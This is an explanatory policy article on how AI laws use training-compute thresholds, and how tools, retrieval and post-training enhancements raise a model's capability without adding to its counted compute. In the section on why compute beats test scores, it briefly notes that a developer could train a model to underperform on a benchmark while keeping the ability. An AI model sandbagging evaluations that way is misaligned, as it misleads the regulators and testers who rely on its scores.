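# Training-compute thresholds and the capability that tools and retrieval add after training

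## What training-compute thresholds measure and what tools add

Several AI laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. Training compute describes a model as it stood when training ended. Somebody can later connect the model to a search engine, a store of documents and a code interpreter (a program that runs code the model writes). The model will then manage tasks that it failed without them, while its training compute changes little or not at all. How this affects a regulator's judgement of the model depends on what the compute figure counts and on what tools contribute that training would otherwise have to supply.

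### Counting the operations

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what text comes next. Training runs huge amounts of text through the model as tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) and adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

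Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training-compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They distinguish the total number of operations used in training from the speed of a chip, which manufacturers quote in operations per second. An Nvidia A100 chip is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, and at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

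For most language models a short formula gives the total to a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token, according to *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four, because each layer needs two calculations of roughly forward-pass size. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that one is for the layer's own parameters and the other is for the error signal passed back to the layer before.

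*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, applies the formula to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10^11, FLOP per token. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat under the EU's threshold. One of Google's TPU v5p chips would need 435 years to do this at its full rated speed. A cluster of 8,960 chips, at a more realistic 40% of rated speed, would need about 44 days.

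The formula also reproduces the figure Meta published for its largest model of that generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25. This is weak confirmation, since Meta may well have used the same formula. When a developer publishes neither the parameter count nor the token count, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the rated speed and the fraction of that speed the chips achieved, typically 30–50%. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" have an error range of a factor of three in either direction, which is wide for an outsider trying to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold, though the developer has much better information.

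### Why parameter count is a poorer measure

Models with the same parameter count can take very different amounts of compute to train, because the formula also depends on the number of training tokens. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the estimated training compute of a dozen small open models, three of which have 8 billion parameters. The model from the data company DatologyAI was trained on 1 trillion tokens and took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Meta's Llama model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 36 times DatologyAI's figure. Even Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-1.7B took nearly eight times as much compute as the DatologyAI model. These gaps are partly deliberate. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for far longer than it would have if it had wanted to reach the same performance with the least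 training compute. This makes sense for a developer that expects to run a model many times and so wants it to be small.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many separate blocks of parameters but send each token through only a few of them. A rule written in parameters would therefore have to choose between counting total parameters and counting active ones. Training compute depends on the active count, because only active parameters are used to process a given token, but knowledge seems to follow the total count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts and found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in the scores of mixture-of-experts models, while active parameters accounted for 41%.

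Li argues more broadly that better training methods keep fitting more reasoning skill into fewer parameters, but can't do the same for arbitrary facts, such as a particular museum's founding year, because nothing else in the model's training implies them. Across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no detectable improvement over time in how many such facts a model of a given size could recall. Parameter count is therefore a bad guide to how well a model reasons but a fair guide to how much it can remember, and a search engine can replace that memory.

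### What a tool adds

A language model only reads and writes text, so a prompt and some ordinary software can connect it to a tool without changing its parameters. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) reprints one such prompt, which states that the model may write Python code, that an external sandbox will run it, and that the output will be returned to help the model reach an answer. The software scans the model's text for a marked block of code, runs it and inserts the result, and the model then continues. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern for search. At each step the model reasons, sends a query or gives its final answer, and everything the tool has returned so far stays in its context.

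Retrieval means fetching relevant text from an outside store, such as the web, and giving it to the model while it answers. The alternative is to store facts in the model's parameters (its "weights"), where space is limited. The studies that Li draws on put the capacity at two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or about 18 to 35 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that parameter count limits how many facts a model can memorise, but not how many it can look up. Recall also improves slowly with size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that, across 16 models of between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, factual recall rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in parameters improved recall by about the same amount. Making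 a model larger does not help it recall events after its training ended or the contents of a company's private files.

Some of the facts that retrieval supplies are already stored in the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test, yet failed to produce 26–34% of them when asked directly. Letting the models think before answering cut the failures to 11–12%, so longer thinking and search are partly substitutes for facts like these.

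A model that works in text alone has to write out every step of an exact calculation. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give the example of checking ten million numbers one by one. A Python loop for this takes a few dozen tokens, however many numbers there are. In prose, the working grows with every number and would overflow any model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) long before the end. Lin and Xu also prove that some answers are practically out of reach without a tool, using a function whose output a text-only model could only guess. That function is rather artificial, and the limit on length seems more important in practice.

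The experiment gave Qwen3-8B 256 attempts at each of 512 very hard competition problems. The version with a Python interpreter solved 15.4% of the set that the text-only model never solved, and failed to solve 1.8% that the text-only model did. The tool-using version had also received extra training, so the interpreter may not account for the whole gain. Surprisingly, an advantage of about 9% remained on problems that depend on abstract insight and leave little to compute.

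A code interpreter probably helps because it does more than arithmetic. In one of Lin and Xu's cases, the model derived a candidate value, the square root of three, from a simple version of the problem, ran code to test it on harder versions, and only then attempted a proof. A model limited to text can reread its work, but it gets no outside signal when it makes a mistake. With an interpreter, wrong code often produces an error message that the model can read before trying again. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that also keeps variables and intermediate results between calls, so the model can revise an earlier computation without starting over.

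### One question, without tools and with them

OpenAI (2025), announcing o3 and o4-mini, gave this example of a user's question: "How will summer energy usage in California compare to last year?"

A model without tools must rely on its parameters alone. It can explain that air conditioning drives summer electricity demand, and it may recall a consumption figure from an earlier year, though not always correctly. If its training text ends before last summer, it has no figure for that summer. Any forecast it offers rests on arithmetic done in words, and may be mostly guesswork even if it reads well.

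With search and Python, the model can look up public utility data, and search again if the first results are incomplete. It then writes a short program to build a forecast. If the program stops with an error because one column contains text instead of numbers, the model reads the error message, corrects the code and runs it again. Then it draws a graph and explains the main factors behind the prediction.

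The same model can produce an answer with tools and one without them, and its recorded training compute is the same for both. The answers differ in inference compute, the computation used each time a trained model runs. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a 70-billion-parameter model read and wrote a total of 20,000 tokens to produce the tool-assisted answer, it would use around 3 × 10^15 FLOP, or roughly one two-billionth of its training compute.

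### Four changes that people run together

When a product improves after its launch, the cause may be any of four things, and announcements tend to bundle them.

| Change | What it alters | Does it add to training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The parameters | Yes |
| More inference compute | How long the model works on an answer, or how many attempts it makes | No |
| A better scaffold | The software around the model that calls tools, keeps notes and feeds results back | No |
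| Access to tools | What the model can look up, run or operate | No, unless someone also trains the model to use them |

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call such techniques "post-training enhancements" and estimate their training and running costs separately. Toolformer, an early model whose tools included a calculator and a search engine, needed extra training equal to about 0.1% of its original training compute, and its answers then cost no more than before. Prompting a model to think step by step needed no training but made each answer about ten times as expensive. LATS, an agent scaffold, also needed no training but multiplied the running cost by about 80 on a coding test.

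The LATS figure affects how to interpret the evidence on tools, because a more elaborate scaffold usually makes the model run for longer. A gain that seems to come from better software may therefore come partly from extra inference compute. Tools also add inference compute, since a model that searches five times has five sets of results to read. Most published comparisons change several things at once, so they can't separate these effects. More computation is also going into runs of this kind. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

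### When tool use becomes part of training

Developers now teach tool use through reinforcement learning, which complicates the last row of the table. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini this way, teaching them when to use a tool as well as how. In a small experiment with number puzzles, *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised the average number of working tool calls from below one per attempt to about one, while accuracy also improved. On a larger scale, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a cloud system in which a model practises operating many kinds of software, with automatic checks on whether each task succeeded.

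Practice of this sort counts as training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up the operations used to generate the attempts, run a reference model over them for comparison, and update the parameters. By the usual rules of thumb, these steps take two, two and six operations per parameter for each token, so a token of practice takes about ten, compared with six in ordinary training. The operations a model uses to write a search query count as training during practice, but as inference when a customer's copy later writes the identical query. Neither total includes the work done by the search engine or the interpreter, since the formulas cover only the model's own arithmetic.

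Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that training-compute thresholds count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually took about 1% as much compute and, in nearly every case they knew of, no more than about 14%. That reason looks weaker now, because OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had increased its reinforcement-learning compute by a further factor of ten while developing o3, though it did not disclose what share of the total this made up.

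A count that includes later training would include the compute used to teach a model to search, but it would not show whether anyone had connected the model to a search engine. Heim and Koessler make a similar distinction, using "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything beyond them, including calls to other software. Under these definitions, training compute is a property of the model and does not cover the tools in the system around it.

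## What current laws count, and where tools appear in them

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes models from systems much as Heim and Koessler do, and its compute threshold applies to models. California and New York have since passed laws with thresholds ten times higher, which also apply to models. Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't affect whether it meets any of these thresholds. Only the EU law lets a regulator apply its strictest rules to a model below the compute threshold, and tools are among the factors the regulator can consider.

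### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Any company that offers one in the EU must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, and most must write technical documentation. If the model presents "systemic risk", the company must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattack. Systemic risks are those that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models and could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale.

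Training compute helps to sort models into both levels. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is a rule of thumb, so a 10^24 FLOP model does not count if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model counts even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

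The AI Act itself sets the compute threshold for systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, which the Commission publishes online through its AI Act Service Desk, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

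The company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the European Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because they don't change what the model is capable of. The Commission strongly advises such companies to describe anything else that affects the model's capabilities, and its examples include "expected tool use". So a company that plans to sell a model with search and a code interpreter would be unwise to base its argument on the model's scores without those tools.

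Read literally, Article 51 treats a model with high-impact capabilities as a systemic risk however little compute its training used, provided that suitable tests and benchmarks show those capabilities. The Commission is supposed to specify these tests in further legislation, but that may be slow. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed systemic-risk criteria among the Commission's "de-prioritised" items. In practice, therefore, the compute figure mostly determines which models are covered. In its answers to common questions, the AI Act Service Desk tells companies with models below 10^25 that they need not notify the Commission or meet the systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission has designated their model.

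### Which operations the EU counts

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the training-compute total includes computation used to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text that a model writes). Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law.

Under the European Commission's working rule, companies should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, in particular every operation that directly contributed to changing its parameters. If a company generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the operations used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. If it merges the parameters of several models, it counts the compute used to train each one.

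Companies do not count safety tests, exploratory research or the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, the count may include the operations that produced those outputs, but it leaves out the larger parent model's training. A model distilled from a 10^26 FLOP parent could therefore have a counted total of 10^24 FLOP. If such a model performs surprisingly well for its counted compute, the effect of the parent's training could easily be mistaken for the effect of tools.

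The compute used to train a model to use tools counts toward the threshold. The compute used to generate the model's attempts as it learns to use a search engine should probably count too, because those attempts contribute to its capabilities, but the guidelines don't mention them. Connecting the finished model to a search engine adds nothing to the total.

The count doesn't necessarily stop when a model goes on sale, despite the recital's wording. In its guidelines, the Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle and expects the company to keep track of the total. If a company released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then used another 2 × 10^24 to improve it, the total would pass the threshold. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

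These totals are also fairly coarse. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% and asks companies to report them to two significant figures.

### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, as long as it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

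Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute. The others are the model's types of input and output, its benchmark and evaluation results, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

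The annex's criterion on benchmarks and evaluations covers the model's autonomy, its scalability and "the tools it has access to". The AI Act Service Desk advises that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. However, the annex sets no weights or minimum scores, so it is hard to predict how the Commission would treat a modest model with excellent tools.

Parameter count is likewise one of several considerations, with no figure attached. The annex doesn't specify whether the count covers total or active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

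The main weakness of designation is that the Commission has to find the model first. A company that trains a model with less than 10^25 floating-point operations has no duty to notify the Commission. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it is also exempt from writing the technical documentation that the Commission could otherwise request. The Commission would probably have to rely on public test results, incident reports or the scientific panel.

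### When somebody else modifies the model

The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model it didn't train as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

The Commission made this test relative because running the same data through a larger model takes more compute. A fixed number would have caught light changes to very large models and missed thorough changes to small ones. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model presents systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

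A company whose modification meets the one-third test takes on a provider's duties, but it has to document only its own changes. If the original model presents systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company has to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were likely to meet the test, but it expected more to do so as companies used more compute to modify models.

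Adding a search engine involves no training, so it can't meet the one-third test. The guidelines also describe typical modifications as training on additional data, though one could argue that the compute figure is only an indicator and that tools can significantly change what a model can do. The guidelines treat a company that builds a model into a product as the provider of an AI system, and its duties under the Act depend mainly on how the system is used. A system that screens job applicants, for example, is "high-risk" under the Act. One for general research would usually carry far lighter duties, however capable its tools made it.

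### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) presents it as a targeted response to practical problems, such as delays in writing technical standards. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems but leaves Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged, including the 10^25 presumption, the designation power and the reference to tools (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

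Two of the amendments concern tools. One makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising most systems built by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The AI Office will therefore usually supervise the whole product if a developer sells its own model with its own search and code interpreter, but national authorities will mostly supervise the system if an unrelated company adds the tools.

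The other revises a rule on suppliers to high-risk systems. A company that supplies a model, tool or other component for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers that offer free and open-source tools to the public are exempt. The agreement helps the provider comply with the high-risk rules but does not affect whether the model counts as a systemic risk.

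The Omnibus also preserves the Commission's power to change the 10^25 figure. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, and the internal note reported by LexisNexis listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

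The threshold was still 10^25 in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object to a change before it takes effect, and can extend that to six. Because so many models are about to pass the threshold, an update would presumably raise it. More models would then fall below it, and the Commission would have to rely more on designation to cover any that tools had made unusually capable.

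Since 2 August, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their availability and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California, New York and the federal government

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. It therefore includes training in tool use, but not the tools themselves. A company is a frontier developer only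 if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself, so a start-up that lightly tunes another company's frontier model isn't one.

California reserves its heavier duties for large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. The revenue test only narrows the group above 10^26, so no company, whatever its revenue, has duties under the law for a model below that figure.

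The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers could tell before training that a definition would cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. All three favour training compute over a test that includes tools, because a developer can't know before training what its customers will connect to the model. Unlike the Commission, the department can't designate an individual model.

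New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, with the same 10^26 figure and a $500 million revenue test. The original bill's distillation clause addressed a known way of getting strong capabilities from relatively little compute, but legislators wrote no equivalent clause for tools.

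The 10^26 figure appeared earlier in federal policy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition of powerful models also mentioned "at least tens of billions of parameters" and included models that somebody could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks well. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

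As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal testing programme. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. A proposal for a 10^25 threshold in US law has also not been adopted. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

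### A 10^24 FLOP model with search and code execution

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 10^24 FLOP. It then spends another 10^21 FLOP teaching the model to use tools, and sells it with web search and a code interpreter. The counted total is:

10^24 + 10^21 = 1.001 × 10^24 FLOP

The tuning adds 0.1% to the total, which still rounds to 1.0 × 10^24 at two significant figures. The search engine and the interpreter add nothing to the total.

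The one-third test would apply only if a different company did the tuning. Even then, the modification would be far too small:

| Numerical trigger | Level (FLOP) | Counted figure (FLOP) | How far below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk presumption | 10^25 | 1.001 × 10^24 | About 10 times |
| California and New York frontier model | 10^26 | 1.001 × 10^24 | About 100 times |
| EU one-third test, original compute known | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^21 | About 330 times |
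| EU one-third test, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 | 10^21 | About 33 times |

The model is already general-purpose under the EU's 10^23 criterion, so its developer has the basic duties with or without the tools.

Suppose the tools improve performance on some task as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute would. On that task, the model with tools would match a model without tools trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. But no law multiplies training compute to account for tools, so the counted total is still 1.001 × 10^24 FLOP and no trigger in the table changes.

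Unlike the authorities in California and New York, the Commission could still act. It could request information from the developer, evaluate the model, and consider the search engine and interpreter when applying Annex XIII. If it designated the model, the developer would have the same risk assessment, incident reporting and security duties as a company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU's Code of Practice explains how to do the testing. The duties would begin when the Commission informed the developer of its decision, and the developer could ask for a reassessment after six months.

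A twenty-fold gain on one task probably wouldn't justify this. The Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and that standard rises as those models improve. It would have a stronger case if the tools helped across many tasks, or if thousands of businesses had adopted the model.

The case would also be more awkward if another company had added the tools. The Annex XIII criterion refers to the tools a model "has access to" without specifying who must provide them. The one-third test wouldn't make the other company a provider of the model, so a designation would fall on the original developer, who might have no control over the finished product.

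## The case for training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that tools add nothing to a model's training-compute total. They want the total to identify which models developers and regulators should examine closely, and they leave it to that examination to determine how dangerous a model is. Pistillo and colleagues take the same position in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article that describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

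### What makes training compute useful for sorting models

The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as its training compute rises. Models with fewer prediction errors usually do better on real tasks, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. These relationships are all imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. The relationship between prediction errors and real tasks is particularly uneven. Pistillo and colleagues describe one case in which early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. So nobody can determine a model's abilities from its training compute. But a general-purpose model trained with a thousandth of the compute of the leading models of its day is very unlikely to match them, which makes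 training compute useful as a first filter.

A developer can also calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and training tokens, whereas capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. Knowing the figure early matters for precautions that have to be in place during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft.

Test scores come later than training compute estimates and are easier to manipulate. A company could choose favourable tests, or train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark while keeping the underlying ability. But if it cuts training compute to stay below a threshold, it generally gets a worse model.

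After training, outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their records allow a rough estimate of the total without revealing the model's design or training data. But a developer could split or outsource the work to keep the recorded figure down.

Finally, training compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers without any special exemption. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in chip rental and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few universities or small start-ups can spend that on one training run. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. The computation a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling roughly every two years, and at that rate the $7 million run would cost about half as much by late 2026.

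Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger relatively cheap duties, mainly notifying the regulator, testing the model and assessing its risks. They would then use the results to determine which expensive safeguards the model needs. They compare this to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and investigates in depth only if it does.

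If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary testing and the regulator can then relax the requirements. A dangerous model below the threshold is a worse problem, because the developer may never have to test it and the regulator may never hear of it. Tools matter to this argument mainly because they could make more models below the threshold dangerous.

### What the filter assumes about tools

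Search engines and code interpreters depend on a base model to decide what to look up, write the code and make sense of the results. One base model may be used in thousands of products with different tools. If the model is above the training-compute threshold, its developer can test it with good tools attached and learn roughly what all those products could do.

Heim and Koessler recommend this approach. They say testers should use fine-tuning and other enhancements to bring out as much of the model's capability as they can, and should repeat the tests periodically. Testing every modified version would be a huge burden and would bring many more companies under regulation. On this view, a filter doesn't need to account for tools as long as it selects every base model worth testing.

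Training compute works as a first filter only if tools don't make models below the threshold dangerous. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect that tools mostly won't. They think enhancements made after training will improve gradually and are unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also cite evidence that some enhancements work better with larger models. The argument would be weaker if small models turned out to gain as much from tools as large ones.

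The point about leapfrogging is plausible, but it concerns how models rank against each other. Suppose that over two years, better tools improve every model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. No model overtakes another, so the prediction holds, but a 10^25 FLOP model with the new tools can do what a 10^26 FLOP model did with the old ones. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP with the old tools, a threshold fixed there now misses dangerous models. The leapfrogging argument therefore supports a compute threshold much more strongly for a regulator who wants to examine the most capable models of the day than for one who wants to examine every model above a fixed level of danger.

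Specialised scientific models are a further difficulty for compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues discuss MegaSyn, a drug-design program that proposed tens of thousands of harmful molecules in less than six hours after researchers switched its goal from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. Heim and Koessler say that biological design programs generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models, and they doubt that compute thresholds suit these programs.

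However, a general-purpose model can call such a program as a tool, and much of the danger would then come from the program. Both could have been trained with far less compute than a general threshold. Separate rules for dangerous biological software would probably address this better than a lower threshold for language models.

### Lowering the threshold by a factor of G

If tools might make models just below the threshold dangerous, regulators could lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler suggest that they could add a safety buffer of about an order of magnitude for future enhancements, and Pistillo and colleagues raise the same possibility.

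Suppose that without tools, models become dangerous at a training compute of T. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain from tools, meaning the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. A model trained with C operations then performs, with its tools, like a model trained with G × C operations and no tools. It reaches the dangerous level when:

G × C = T, so C = T / G

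If T is 10^26 and G is 10, the threshold should be 10^25.

The result is quite sensitive to G. Heim and Koessler cite gains of 5 to 20 times from post-training enhancements, which include tools, while Pistillo and colleagues give 5 to 30. With T at 10^26, a G of 5 puts the threshold at 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's, and a G of 30 puts it at about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the EU's.

It's also easy to count the gain from tools twice. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should set thresholds based on enhanced systems such as ChatGPT, because those are what people use. A threshold set that way already allows for today's tools, so the buffer should cover only future improvements.

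For example, suppose models without tools become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, today's tools add as much capability as a 5-fold increase in training compute, and tools in two years will add as much as a 20-fold increase. A regulator who tests today's models with their tools will find that the danger starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The gain from tools will grow by only a further factor of 4, so the right threshold is 5 × 10^24. Dividing by the full 20 would give 10^24, which is five times too low.

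T also changes over time. Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute, and Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that, for language models, this improvement is equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. This lowers the compute at which models become dangerous, regardless of any change in tools. But Heim and Koessler think it could be justified to raise a threshold if testing shows that models of a given size are less dangerous than regulators feared, or if society gets better at defending itself.

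### Why there is no single value of G

Calculating G requires choosing a task, measuring how much the tool improves performance on it, and working out how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. G therefore depends heavily on how quickly performance on that task rises with training.

Suppose a search engine adds 5 points to a model's score on each of two tests. On the first test, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, so the search engine has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or about 3. On the second, a tenfold increase adds only 2 points, so the search engine has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^2.5, or about 316. If T is 10^26, the first test suggests a threshold of about 3 × 10^25 and the second about 3 × 10^23.

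Some gains have no compute equivalent. G has no finite value for questions about yesterday's news, for example, because more training on older text would never supply the answers. By contrast, a code interpreter probably does little for a model writing a condolence letter, so G is close to 1 in that case.

An average over many tasks may not be useful. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know how much tools help a model find and exploit software flaws. A large gain on trivia questions would raise the average but give the regulator almost no information about that.

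Heim and Koessler recognise the same problem in proposals to regulate by "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods. Somebody has to choose how to measure performance. Prediction error changes smoothly with compute but is only distantly related to real-world harm. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant, but they are harder to run and their scores can jump suddenly. Heim and Koessler suggest a standard set of benchmarks as a possibility, but for now they recommend against using effective compute in regulation.

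This is slightly at odds with their suggestion of a buffer, also expressed in equivalent training compute. The two are compatible if the buffer is only a rough allowance for ignorance. A regulator could reasonably pick a factor of 10 because it falls within the range of published estimates, then revise it after testing some models just below the threshold. But it couldn't defend 10 as a measurement of how much tools add in general.

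### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. Covered developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results, bring in an independent evaluator and report serious incidents.

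The threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, which is what the formula gives when G is 10. Anthropic cites only its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs, not the formula. It adds that this amount may fall over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

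Under Anthropic's test, a developer must meet the compute threshold and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

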